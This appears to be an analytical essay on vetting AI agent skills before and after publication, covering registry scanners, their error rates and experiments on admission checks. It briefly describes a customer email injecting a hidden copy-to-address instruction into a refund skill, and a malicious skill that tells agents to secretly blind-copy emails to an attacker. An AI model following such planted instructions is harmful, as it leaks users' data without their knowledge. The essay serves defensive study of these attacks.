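The wait gives people who use "unstable" time to report problems. Debian's *A short introduction to migrations* explains that a serious bug report filed in time stops a package from moving. The report doesn't count if the older version in "testing" has the same bug, because the new version wouldn't make things worse. The software also checks that the change doesn't make other packages impossible to install.

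Debian's system therefore quarantines a package for cautious users while everyone else uses it on probation. The wait can reveal faults because some people are already using the package. A company could do the same by letting a pilot group use a skill while other employees wait.

"Cooldowns" spread in 2025 and 2026 among package managers, the programs that download code libraries for developers. With a cooldown, the package manager ignores any new release until it is a certain number of days old. The developer relies on other people to discover a malicious release and have it removed in that time. A cooldown can't reveal that a harmless release fails on the developer's own system, because the developer hasn't run it yet.

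A similar wait could help companies that install public skills. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack on ClawHub, where security researchers identified 1,184 malicious skills within weeks of the registry's launch. A company that waited before installing new skills would have avoided any that the researchers exposed in the meantime. Since the discoveries took weeks, a wait of a few days might have been too short to avoid many of them.

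Outsiders won't inspect the refund draft, because it exists only inside the retailer. If the retailer quarantines the draft for a week and nobody reads or tests it, the retailer will learn nothing about it. Waiting for others to find malicious code makes sense for skills from a public registry, but a company has to use its own skills to find their faults.

### How many uses are enough

A skill with no recorded failures can still have a substantial failure rate. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n successful uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with the record, which is about 3/n for larger n. Lonkar uses the same kind of 95% limit for simulated conditions with no harmful acceptances.

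The table shows how long it takes to collect a clean record if each person uses the skill five times a week.

| Clean uses | Failure rate still possible | One person | Ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2 weeks | 1 working day |
| 30 | 10% | 6 weeks | 3 working days |
| 100 | 3% | 20 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 60 weeks | 6 weeks |

A skill that fails a quarter of the time could easily get through a two-week probation with one user, while with ten users the limit is a failure rate of about 3%. Companies should therefore set the length of a probation in verified uses, with a number of days only as a minimum.

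A 3% chance of failure might be acceptable when the failure is an awkward apology, but not when it is a duplicate payment. To show that duplicate payments happen less than once in 1,000 refunds, the retailer would need about 3,000 uses without one, which would take ten people more than a year. For a risk like that, having a person continue to approve each payment makes more sense.

The calculation also holds only if future tasks resemble past ones. Ten people in Dublin could complete 100 refunds without a problem and learn nothing about American orders. Even if 2% of the pilot's refunds were American, there would be a 13% chance of seeing none in 100 uses. If two of the ten people worked in Ohio, the pilot would include about 20 American refunds in two weeks. The first of them could expose the problem with the VAT step if someone checked the tax entries as well as the payment.

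## The case for open sharing behind an automatic security scan

A pilot in Dublin and Ohio takes weeks, and supporters of open sharing think few skills need that much caution. They would let any employee publish a skill to the whole organization immediately. Most skills do low-risk work, such as formatting a meeting summary, and a colleague who finds one useless can stop using it. The danger is a malicious skill, because the people who install it may notice the harm too late. A program can check for malicious skills in minutes, so nobody has to read every submission.

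Anthropic works partly this way. In the post *Lessons from building Claude Code*, Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar writes that no central team decides which skills enter the internal marketplace. A skill's owner judges when it has caught on and then opens a pull request to add it. Anthropic also logs which skills its employees use, so it can find the popular ones and those that agents load less often than expected.

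### Claude's "Open" setting

Under "Open", a member clicks "Publish to org" and the skill goes into the organization's library without an owner's approval. Anthropic only lets the author make it available for colleagues to install. If the Dublin worker published the refund skill this way, a colleague in Ohio could install it the same day, but nobody would get it without choosing to.

An organization that hasn't chosen a publishing setting gets one that depends on its plan:

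| Organization | Publishing starts as | Scan of new skills |
|---|---|---|
| Team plan | "Open", or "Off" if it had turned off an older setting for organization-wide sharing | None |
| Enterprise plan with scanning on | "Open" | Yes |
| Enterprise plan with scanning off or unavailable | "Requires review", or "Open" if it already had the older sharing setting on | None |

According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the scan launched on August 6, 2026 as an opt-in beta for Enterprise customers. It is now on by default for Enterprise organizations that hadn't made a choice before October 2, as Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* explains.

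By default, an Enterprise organization gets open publishing behind a scan, or generally a human reviewer if the scan isn't available to it. Anthropic has therefore made the scan the default substitute for a human reviewer. Team plans get open publishing with neither a scan nor a reviewer, which is hard to defend even for those who favor open sharing behind a scan, because they rely on the scan to make sharing safe.

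### What the scan does

Claude scans a skill's files when someone uploads or edits the skill. According to Anthropic, the signs Claude looks for include hidden code execution, sending data to an outside service and tampering with Claude's safeguards. Most scans take one or two minutes, and nobody can use the skill until the scan finishes.

| Result | What it means | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Claude found nothing concerning | The skill installs normally, with no message |
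| Caution | Claude couldn't fully verify the skill | People can use it after acknowledging a warning banner |
| Block | Claude found malicious content | Nobody can use it unless an owner or library manager allows that version |

A new skill appears in an "Open" library only after it passes the scan. Anthropic's guide for administrators describes a caution as passing with a warning, so a skill with a caution presumably appears too. Each colleague then has to decide whether to use it. Anthropic advises using such a skill only if you trust its source, but most people trust their coworkers, and the coworker who shared the skill may not know what the agent wrote.

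An author whose skill fails the scan has to change it, because uploading the same files again returns the stored result. Owners and library managers may see an "Allow anyway" button, which Anthropic is still rolling out. It works for cautions as well as blocks and removes the banner for everyone with access to that version, so one administrator can hide the scan's warning from the whole company. Claude scans each new version, but a scan at upload can't cover material that changes afterward.

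### Where the scan does not apply

The exceptions cover a good deal of ordinary use:

- Team plans and individual plans don't include the scan.
- Skills that a company uploads through Anthropic's programming interface, including from its developer console, go unscanned. Anthropic tells these customers to rely on the review checklist and to fix the version their agents load.
- Organizations that manage their own encryption keys, have Anthropic retain no data, or use the configuration for American health-privacy law can't use it.
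- Skills that were in the organization before scanning began keep working without a scan.
- Skills that arrive through a connected tool server are exempt, as are the servers themselves.
- An organization with custom roles can apply scanning to some roles and not others.
- Skills that people create with Claude rely on Claude's built-in safeguards instead.

The last exception matters most for agent-written skills. In the refund draft, the instruction to copy each confirmation to a second address came from a customer's email. Claude could have written it down in good faith, so catching it would depend on the same safeguards that had let it into the draft.

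Anthropic's documentation is unclear about whether publishing a skill made with Claude triggers a scan. Anthropic describes scanning as a check on third-party skills people upload, but says in its publishing instructions that Claude automatically checks every submitted version if scanning is on. Both would be true if skills made with Claude were scanned when published but not when created. A company can check by publishing a harmless skill made with Claude and looking for a scan result in the "Inventory" tab.

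### How far scanners agree

Anthropic's article on scanning gives no error rates. The best public evidence comes from ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, which also lets people publish without waiting for human approval. OpenClaw's *Publishing* explains that the registry validates and stores each release, then starts automated security checks. A new release may stay out of normal installs until the checks finish.

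In *After the Party*, a September study of the registry, Xiong and Zhang (2026) collected its listings in March, June and July. The number of skills nearly doubled in 91 days, from 33,399 to 65,175. They compared the results of three scanners on the 61,990 skills for which all three gave a clear answer. One scanner uses a language model, one matches risky patterns in code and text, and the third, VirusTotal, combines the results of many antivirus engines.

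The scanners disagreed on 23,702 skills, or 38%. Of the 24,148 skills flagged by at least one scanner, only 446 were flagged by all three. When the scanners agreed, they almost always rated the skill clean. Most flags were for "suspicious" rather than "malicious" skills. The language-model scanner marked 22,862 skills as suspicious and one as malicious.

To see which scanner results were right, two people with software security experience judged 180 skills without seeing those results. They flagged any skill with a definite concern that a person should look at, including risks to privacy or money, even if the skill wasn't malicious. After settling their disagreements, they had flagged 69 skills.

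| Scanner | Skills needing attention that it flagged | Its flags that people agreed with | Acceptable skills it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.1% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Pattern matching | 21.7% | 74.8% | 95.4% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 50.7% | 84.5% |

Even unanimous agreement among the scanners was a poor guide. People judged that about 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged needed attention. Xiong and Zhang warn that "scanner consensus is not correctness" and that a majority vote can't substitute for the truth.

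These percentages describe a pool of 276 skills, not the whole registry. Xiong and Zhang could audit only skills whose current files exactly matched an archive from March, and those skills may differ from the rest. Even so, the result makes it hard to justify skipping further review after a clean scan.

Part of the explanation is that the scanners check different things. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), a team from OpenClaw and NVIDIA, studied 67,453 ClawHub skills, including results from NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's own automatic review judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Of the 25,504 that the review judged merely suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%.

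VirusTotal checks a skill's files for known malware, while SkillSpector examines what the skill's instructions and permissions would let an agent do. One skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer got SkillSpector's highest risk score, 100, but a clean verdict from the registry. The skill uses a login the user already has and discloses this. Such a warning helps people understand what they are accepting, but it would be wrong to block the skill because of it.

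Koc and colleagues don't assume the registry's verdicts are correct, because a language model produced nearly all of them. They recommend combining several kinds of check and having people decide disputed cases.

### A small test of SkillSpector

NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* scans skills for 64 patterns in 16 categories, such as instructions to ignore safety rules or code that sends passwords over a network. Each critical finding adds 50 points to a risk score, each high finding 25, each medium finding 10 and each low finding 5, and the total is multiplied by 1.3 if the skill includes scripts. A score above 50 produces a recommendation not to install the skill. An optional second stage uses a language model to judge the context and remove false alarms.

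Workloft, a small company that runs its own agents, tested the first stage on what those agents load and on 61 skills and commands from a plugin catalog that it hadn't installed. Alfred and Bob (2026) report in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* that SkillSpector made 276 findings of high or critical severity in 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. That count excludes another 5,174 alerts from a single rule about bundled code libraries.

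Workloft's staff reviewed all 276 findings by hand and found nothing malicious. Seven findings were accurate. Three of these concerned settings that Workloft keeps broad on purpose, and four concerned two older skills that told the agent to read a credentials file directly. The other 269 were false positives, some from documentation and test files and others from skills that quoted a typical attack to warn the agent against it.

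Workloft then planted ten malicious skills of its own. A gate that stopped anything with a high or critical finding blocked nine of them, while SkillSpector's default score would have let four through. The stricter gate would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items, or 38%.

Ten planted skills are too few to measure a detection rate. Catching nine of them is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, and Workloft wrote all ten for the test. The false alarms are better evidence because they came from files not written for the test. But more than half of the 107 items were ones Workloft hadn't installed, the test covered only one company, and the scanner ran without its language model.

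An earlier Workloft run had a similar result. In *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, Churchill (2026) reports that almost all the skills marked "do not install" were official plugins from the software's own vendors. Churchill concluded that nobody should let such a scanner block skills automatically, because people who see mostly false alarms stop reading them. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* instead recommends blocking any release with a critical or high finding until someone fixes the problem or formally accepts the risk.

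The two positions are closer than they sound. By November, Workloft had an automatic gate, but it treated a block as a request for human review. NVIDIA's rule also requires someone with the authority to accept a risk. In both cases, only skills that the scan doesn't flag skip human review, so the reviewer time saved depends on how often the scan flags a skill.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Let b be the share of skills that are malicious, d the share of those that the scanner detects, and f the share of harmless skills that it wrongly flags. Then:

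share of alarms that are right = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose 157 of 98,380 public skills are malicious, and a scanner detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises about 141 correct alarms and 4,911 false ones, so about 3% of its alarms are correct.

The figure of 157 comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community sites that index public code. Pattern matching and a language model picked out 4,287 suspicious ones. The team ran each of these in an isolated environment with fake passwords, for up to 60 seconds at a time, and found 762 whose behavior warranted review. Two researchers reviewed them all and confirmed 157 as malicious. The sites later removed or delisted every one.

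Liu and colleagues calculated that at most 1.1% of the alarms from Cisco's Skill Scanner were correct, even if it had caught every malicious skill. That is a smaller share than for the hypothetical scanner above.

Precision figures from test sets can therefore mislead. Liu and colleagues report 99.6% precision for their full method on a set in which half the skills were malicious. On such a set, 95% of the invented scanner's alarms would be correct. NVIDIA gives a precision of about 87% for SkillSpector with its language model. A scanner that caught 90% of the malicious January skills could reach that precision only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless skill in 4,700. NVIDIA's figure probably refers to security weaknesses in general, which are much more common than malice.

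The count of 157 is a lower bound. The researchers rechecked 413 of the suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed and classified 93% as containing harmful behavior that their short runs hadn't triggered. If all the suspicious skills were malicious, the share in January would have been about 4% instead of 0.16%. That is difficult to reconcile with their other finding that most of the unconfirmed skills among the 762 were harmless tools.

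Other counts are higher still. Koc and colleagues cite an audit by Koi Research that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites an estimate from Cisco that one campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry. The table applies the same hypothetical scanner to each estimate.

| Source of the estimate | Malicious skills | Alarms that are right | Malicious skills among those that pass |
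|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, confirmed cases | 0.16% | 3% | 1 in 5,900 |
| ClawHub's automatic verdicts | 0.3% | 5% | 1 in 3,100 |
| Liu and colleagues, if the unconfirmed cases count | 4% | 43% | 1 in 220 |
| Koi Research's audit of ClawHub | 12% | 71% | 1 in 71 |
| Cisco's estimate for ClawHub | 20% | 82% | 1 in 39 |

The estimates differ partly because attacks come in bursts. A single publisher made 85 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and attributes the pattern among them to a few large campaigns. The registry also grew quickly. Cisco's 20% implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, but ClawHub had more than 33,000 by March 20, when the same 800 would have been about 2%. An alarm during a campaign deserves much more attention than the yearly average suggests.

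None of these figures comes from inside a company, and Liu and colleagues caution that their own may not apply inside one. Employees probably publish malicious skills less often than anonymous strangers do, which would make an even larger share of alarms false. Hostile text can still get in through a customer's email or a public skill that someone copies.

Scanning can still be worthwhile even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose the retailer's employees publish 500 harmless skills a year. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a person would have to read 25 of them instead of all 500. At the rate Workloft saw, they would have to read about 190. The scanner's error rate on the company's own skills is therefore worth measuring before the company decides whether it can do without a reviewer. It could do this with little effort by scanning the skills it already uses and checking every alarm, as Workloft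 did.

### Malice and error

A scan for hostile content doesn't check whether a refund procedure is correct. The VAT step would pass because it sends nothing to a stranger and hides nothing from the user, and Ohio's agents would then file the wrong tax entries. Anthropic acknowledges that its scan won't catch a skill that behaves in unintended ways without being malicious.

The scan is much better suited to catching the second email address in the draft. One skill that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious included instructions for agents to send a blind copy of every email to an attacker without mentioning it. About 84% of the weaknesses they recorded in malicious skills were in SKILL.md files, so a scanner has to interpret plain-language instructions as well as code.

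Some scanners also check for a few problems that aren't malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector has a pattern for descriptions that match too many requests, so it might flag "asks for money back", though only at medium severity. None of its 64 patterns covers whether an American refund needs a credit note.

Open sharing relies on colleagues to judge whether a skill is correct and useful, and the public evidence that users will do this is weak. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's skills had neither a star nor a comment, and fewer than 2% had any comments. Popularity was also an inconsistent signal. In the June data, skills with more downloads were more likely to still be listed in July, but among the older skills, those with more downloads were less likely to be.

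Colleagues are better placed than strangers on a public registry to ask a skill's author what a step is for and to see whether the work comes out right. These checks should be enough for a skill that formats meeting notes, where anyone can recognize a bad result and it wastes only a few minutes. They work less well for the refund skill, because its faulty tax entry reaches an accountant and not the worker who issued the refund.

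A clean scan could make this worse if people take it as approval of the procedure. A library under "Open" should at least make clear that "passed" refers only to security.

A company can set different rules for different employees. On Enterprise plans, even under "Open", Anthropic sends a submission to a reviewer if the author's custom role doesn't allow publishing to the whole organization. The retailer could give such a role to the support staff whose skills issue refunds, and let everyone else publish after a scan.

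## What happens to a skill library when the admission check is removed

Supporters of probation and of open sharing both count on being able to delete bad skills later and leave the library as good as it was before. Supporters of stricter gates doubt that the damage is so easy to undo. Researchers can test this by letting an agent add every skill it drafts to one library and only those that pass a check to another, then comparing the two.

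The most direct test comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent five rounds of work and added new skills after each. When every draft skill went into the library, the agent improved for three rounds and then lost most of its gains. When drafts first had to pass a set of checks, it improved in every round. Deleting the worst skills from the unchecked library afterward barely helped.

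### The Tencent experiment

The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark in which an agent runs commands in an isolated computer environment and a program checks the result. Shang and colleagues split the 89 tasks into 50 for the agent to learn from, 14 for testing new skills, and 25 for a final test. The agent ran on the model Hy3 and started with three general skills that people had written. In each round, it attempted each of the 50 tasks three times, and the system then drafted skills from the records of these attempts.

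The agent had the whole skill library in its prompt during every task, unlike an agent that opens SKILL.md files as needed. The system also used existing skills as reference material when drafting new ones.

In the checked version, called Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, a skill can move through three tiers:

- Cold: the system has recorded the draft, but the agent can't see it.
- Warm: the skill has passed three checks on its own. It has the required fields in the right format. The agent does at least as well on the 14 test tasks with the skill as without it. A language model, asked once, finds no invented facts, unsafe advice or contradictions with existing skills.
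- Hot: the agent can use the skill. To choose Hot skills, the system starts with an empty set and measures how well the agent does on the 14 tasks with each Warm skill added. It keeps the skill that helps most and repeats this until no remaining skill raises the score.

The last step is for skills that work on their own but conflict with each other, like the retailer's two refund skills. A Warm skill that adds nothing to the set stays Warm.

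| Round | Pass rate, every draft admitted | Skills | Pass rate, with checks | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 46% | 3 | 46% | 3 |
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

The two libraries performed about equally for the first three rounds, with the unchecked one slightly ahead in the second. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the checks refusing some good skills along with the bad. A company that ran a trial for only a few weeks could easily conclude that the checks were a waste of time.

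Most of the eventual damage from removing the check was on the hardest tasks. The unchecked library's pass rate on the 17 hard tasks fell from 53% in the second round to 35% in the fifth, the same rate as with only the three starting skills. The library with checks reached 59%.

Shang and colleagues also removed the checks one at a time.

| Version | Pass rate after five rounds | Skills |
|---|---|---|
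| All checks | 72% | 37 |
| No format check | 70% | 37 |
| No review by a language model | 68% | 40 |
| No selection of skills that work together | 64% | 58 |
| No test of each skill on the 14 tasks | 62% | 45 |

Each task is worth two points, so the agent solved one fewer task without the format check and two fewer without the review. Chance could explain either difference. Removing either of the two checks that ran the agent had a larger effect, with five fewer tasks solved without the individual test and four fewer without the joint selection. That fits the ablations of GRASP, where most of the benefit also came from acting on test results.

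### Why deleting the bad skills recovered so little

After the fifth round, Shang and colleagues deleted eight harmful skills from the unchecked library. The pass rate rose from 50% to 52%, a difference of one task.

They attribute this to the bad skills having already shaped later ones. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a program that tracks changes to code, appeared in the third round. In the fourth round, the system used it to draft two more skills, for merging and rebasing. After the original was gone, the agent still had the other two, and it kept failing four of the seven Git tasks in the final test set.

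The same thing could happen with refunds. Suppose an agent with the Dublin refund skill loaded drafts a skill for exchanges and copies the VAT step into it. The company later finds the error and deletes the refund skill. Ohio's agents stop filing VAT notes for refunds but keep filing them for exchanges, and nothing in the exchange skill shows where the step came from.

To estimate how much these descendants mattered, Shang and colleagues also deleted every skill that descended from the eight. This recovered 6.7 of the 12.3 points lost between the peak and the final round, compared with 1.7 from deleting only the originals. They call this an oracle because existing skill libraries don't record which skills were in use when a new one was written. That is true of most libraries, but a system that puts skills in prompts could easily record which ones it used.

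The conclusion that no later cleanup could restore the library is too strong, because the agent's model never changed and the skills are text files. Restoring a copy of the library from the third round should bring the pass rate back to about 62%, with some random variation. The company would lose the 74 skills added since then, including any good ones, and it would first have to notice the decline. Still, the decline is "irreversible" only if the company has to delete skills one by one because it saved no dated copies. The better argument for checking skills before admitting them is that the checked library's final pass rate was ten points above the unchecked library's highest.

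### How much weight the Tencent result can bear

The fall from 62% to 50% is six tasks out of 50. The 95% intervals are about 48% to 74% for the peak and about 37% to 63% for the final round, so they overlap heavily. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that single rounds are hard to tell apart and rely on the trends, which they think could not arise by chance with 50 tasks, but they don't test this. They used the same 50 tasks for both libraries, so a task-by-task comparison would be more precise than these intervals suggest. But the paper reports only one five-round history for each arrangement, and the agent might have written different skills in another run.

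The skills came from these same 50 tasks, so a skill can help by recording a task's solution, which is no use on a new task. On the 25 tasks used in neither the drafting nor the checks, the checked library raised the pass rate from 32% to 44%, a gain of three tasks. Four other models gained between 8 and 16 points from the same skills. Shang and colleagues compared the checked library only with the starting skills on those 25 tasks, so the results don't show what happens without checks.

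Both libraries were tested on new tasks only in InterCode, a set of 200 requests that each take a single command. The agent got 57.5% right with the starting skills, 65.5% with the 179 unchecked skills and 69.0% with the 37 checked ones. The unchecked library, though supposedly contaminated, still improved on the starting skills by eight points. It trailed the checked library by seven tasks, which could well be chance.

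Library size is another possible explanation. The unchecked library put 179 skills in the prompt and the checked one 37, and a model may do worse with a longer prompt. Shang and colleagues could have tested this with 37 skills drawn at random from the 179. The unchecked library scored only 48% after the first round, when it had 35 skills, so a small library isn't enough for a high score. However, those 35 skills came from one round of experience, while the checked library's 37 came from five.

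Each check relied on only 42 results, from three runs of each of 14 tasks, so the smallest possible improvement was 2.4 points. If each of the 37 Hot skills had really raised the score by that much, the total rise would have been 88 points, more than an agent that already passed a third to a half of such tasks could gain. Some of those skills were almost certainly admitted by luck. The checks may have worked mainly by keeping out skills that did obvious harm.

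Shang and colleagues say that testing a skill needs no calls to a language model. This can't be right, because the test runs the agent, a language model that chooses a command at every step. Without the admission check, the library grew by about 35 skills a round. Testing that many drafts once each on 14 tasks would take 490 runs, compared with 150 for the round's actual work.

The experiment is good evidence that a skill library without an admission check can stop improving even as its owner keeps adding to it, but weaker evidence about how often this happens or how large the loss would be elsewhere.

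### An unchecked skill writer on two benchmarks

*SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a second comparison, with stronger models and many more tasks. Its system controls what an agent may learn from each run. It splits the run into subtasks and attributes each result to a skill, the agent's own exploration, or the environment. Only a successful subtask in which the agent discovered something reusable can change the library. If the Dublin agent worked out the credit note for itself, that could become a skill. If a refund failed because the accounting system was down, the system would keep the record for diagnosis and leave the library unchanged.

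The comparison is with a skill writer called skill-creator, which turns finished runs into skills without the admission check. Both libraries started empty and grew as the agent worked through the benchmark. The table gives pass rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 software repair tasks.

| Benchmark and model | No skills | Unchecked writer | SkillsVote |
|---|---|---|---|
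| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.2 | 51.1% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 mini | 51.7% | 47.6% | 52.8% |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 80.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 47.6% | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 mini | 46.9% | 49.2% | 49.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.5 | 58.4% | 55.8% | 59.6% |

SkillsVote was ahead in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other. In three of the six, including both with GPT-5.5, the strongest model, the agent did worse with unchecked skills than with no skills. The differences are much smaller than Tencent's, though, and several could be due to chance.

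The results on hard tasks also differ from Tencent's. On the 30 hard tasks in Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.2 passed 40.7% without skills, 38.7% with the unchecked library and 34.0% with SkillsVote's checked library. GPT-5.5 also did slightly better on these tasks with the unchecked library than with the checked one. Only GPT-5.4 mini did better with the checked library, as in Tencent's results, passing 30.0% with it and 23.3% with the unchecked one.

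Besides its admission check, SkillsVote has a separate agent that searches the library before each task and picks a few skills to show. In a test on hard tasks, showing the growing library directly gained 3.3 points from the tasks it helped and lost 6.7 from those it hurt. With the search step, gains and losses were 6.0 points each. Weak skills in a library can therefore do less harm if something keeps them away from tasks they don't fit. This gives some support for ranking new skills low, as Zep does.

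The largest gains came from a library that Liu, Yang and colleagues built on an earlier set of similar tasks and then froze. It raised Terminal-Bench scores by 7.8 points for GPT-5.2, 5.8 for GPT-5.4 mini and 1.4 for GPT-5.5. An agent that learns as it works has only a few skills early on, backed by little evidence, so a company might do better to develop a library on one group's work before anyone else depends on it.

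### Filters on skills that can overrule the agent

The largest loss in any of these studies came from HASP, the system described in *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026). Its skills are small programs that inspect what the agent is about to do and can change it. For example, if the agent is about to answer a question without having read a source, a skill can send it back to search.

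During training, the system drafts new programs from the agent's failures and puts them through two filters. The first checks that the code runs and returns a valid result on sample situations. In the second, a "teacher" model scores the draft on its idea, trigger and remedy, whether it can run, and how useful it seems. A draft that refines how the agent handles a known kind of failure needs a score of 0.60 out of 1, and one that opens a new category needs 0.75. Liu, Ming and colleagues set the higher bar because each new category gives the agent more to choose from on every later question.

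They then removed the filters and measured accuracy on three sets of questions that require web searches.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| New skills, both filters | 60.3% |
| No new skills at all | 59.3% |
| New skills, run check only | 48.8% |
| New skills, teacher review only | 47.2% |
| New skills, no filter | 36.3% |

Each filter alone prevented about half of the damage. The system plausibly needs both, because code that runs can still do the wrong thing, and a sensible idea can come with broken code.

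The filters kept out most of the harm, but they couldn't guarantee that new skills would be useful. On these questions, adding skills with both filters in place gained only one point over adding none, while adding them without filters lost 23. With another training method, the agent did better with a fixed library (62.5%) than with a growing one and both filters (56.7%). Growth helped more in mathematics, with a gain of 2.7 points under the main training method.

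HASP's results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary skill. An agent can ignore bad advice in a SKILL.md file, but HASP's skills are programs that can replace the agent's next action. HASP also trained its model on runs that the skills had altered, so a bad skill could change the model in ways that deleting the skill would not undo.

### Five conditions on changes to one skill

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiEvoSkill*, tested a gate on revisions to a single skill. Several models, which they call jurors, try sample tasks with the old and new versions. The new version must raise the average score, must not lower any juror's score by more than a set amount, and must leave a large enough share of jurors scoring at least as well as before. It must also pass two checks on the skill's structure, a chart of steps. A program checks that the chart is well formed, and language models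 look for missing or contradictory prerequisites.

Removing any one condition lowered the final score on all three sets of planning tasks, by between 1.5 and 14.7 points. The three conditions on scores mattered most. On plans for everyday tasks from WikiHow, removing any one of them lowered the score by at least 13 points, while removing the review of prerequisites lowered it by 2.4.

Those losses are suspiciously large. Even without the rule about the share of jurors, for instance, a new version had to raise the average and could not hurt anyone much. Changes that met both conditions seem unlikely to leave the skill 14.7 points worse on new tasks, unless they fitted the sample tasks too closely or the results varied a lot between runs. Du and colleagues report only one score for each variant, so there is no way to tell. They do warn that a skill can overfit sample tasks that the gate reuses.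 The scores also measure how closely a plan matches a reference plan, and nobody carried the plans out.

### A regression gate that its builders switched off

The strongest evidence against a gate comes from *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the delivery company SF Express, which built a gate for its own work. The company's agent audits appeals over damaged parcels. It approves or rejects each appeal and assigns a category, following a written set of rules that works much like a skill.

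In the automated version, the agent tries 15 cases per round. Another model sorts the errors by cause, such as a missing rule or conflicting rules, and proposes changes to the text. The gate then reruns the previous round's 15 cases. If the share of correct approvals and rejections drops by more than two percentage points, the system discards all of that round's changes.

Zha and colleagues ran the process three times with the gate and three times without, and tried the finished rules on 139 other cases.

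| Model and measure | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, approve or reject | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, approve or reject | 80.3% | 80.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, category | 46.5% | 50.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, category | 45.3% | 50.4% |

The gate made no difference to approvals and lowered the score on categories by about five points, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). It was switched off for deployment, although one caption in the paper describes it as always on during training.

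The design of the gate probably explains the result. It checked only approvals and rejections, so it could discard changes that improved the categories. With only 15 cases, each error moved the score by 6.7 points, so one extra error was enough to reject a whole round of changes, including the good ones. Without the gate, the rules still had some protection because a separate check refused any edit that didn't match the exact text it was meant to change.

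The gate also compared each version of the rules only with the one before, so it could approve a long series of improvements even if the agent would do better on that measure with no rules. Opus got 82.7% of approvals right without rules, 74.1% with the first draft and 80.6% with the refined version. Zha and colleagues think strong models defer to written rules even when their own judgment is better. The rules did help with categories, where Opus scored only 36.7% without them.

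An earlier phase of refinement, in which people edited the rules, gives some support to correcting rules after they are in use. Accuracy on fresh cases fell from 90% to 70% in the fifth round because of a rule added in the third. The team investigated and found that the audit system displays a parcel's current liability code, not the original one, which no document had mentioned. They fixed the rule, and accuracy returned to 90%. With at most 20 cases a round, those swings amount to four cases or fewer, but the team did find the undocumented behavior by letting a bad rule run where people would see the errors.

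The same project also provides the best argument for measuring changes. Someone on the production side redesigned the policy by hand, replacing 62 rules with a decision tree of four, and nobody tested it before it went into use. Zha and colleagues put the loss in accuracy at 9 to 11 points. On the cases used to refine the original rules, five models averaged 66.8% with the new tree, compared with 78.9% with the original rules and 70.3% with no rules. They conclude that even experienced practitioners can't reliably predict which changes will preserve accuracy. Although the team switched off its automatic gate, it still wants every change measured against a fixed set of cases.

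### A library that tolerated failed runs

*FlowEvo* (Ren, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 134 household tasks in a text game, such as heating a cup and putting it on a coffee machine. When the agent succeeds, the system turns its actions into a template that it can replay on similar tasks. The agent passed 85.6% of the tasks, compared with 84.1% when it also learned from failed runs, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.125). Mislabeling 20% of successes and failures lowered the pass rate by 1.7 percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

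In Ren and colleagues' ablation, managing skills after admission added 5.0 points, more than the success requirement did. They credit a later check in which the system sometimes withholds a skill and compares results with and without it. After at least five uses and three tasks without the skill, the system suppresses it if the success rate is more than ten points lower with the skill than without it.

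In one run, the system suppressed a skill for placing two objects after 2 of 14 attempts with the skill had succeeded, compared with 1 of 3 without it. If the skill had made no difference, a result at least that unfavorable would still happen about 46% of the time. Those 17 attempts were all the two-object tasks in the benchmark, so the suppression came too late to help with any of them. In another run, the suppression came earlier, with four such tasks left, and the agent passed one. The five points must therefore have come mostly from other parts of the system or from differences between runs.

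A simpler explanation is that the library had little room for bad skills. It ended with seven templates and 18 examples, covering six kinds of recurring task. Ren and colleagues also kept other checks when they dropped the success requirement, including one for duplicates and one for whether a skill could run.

### Why the results differ

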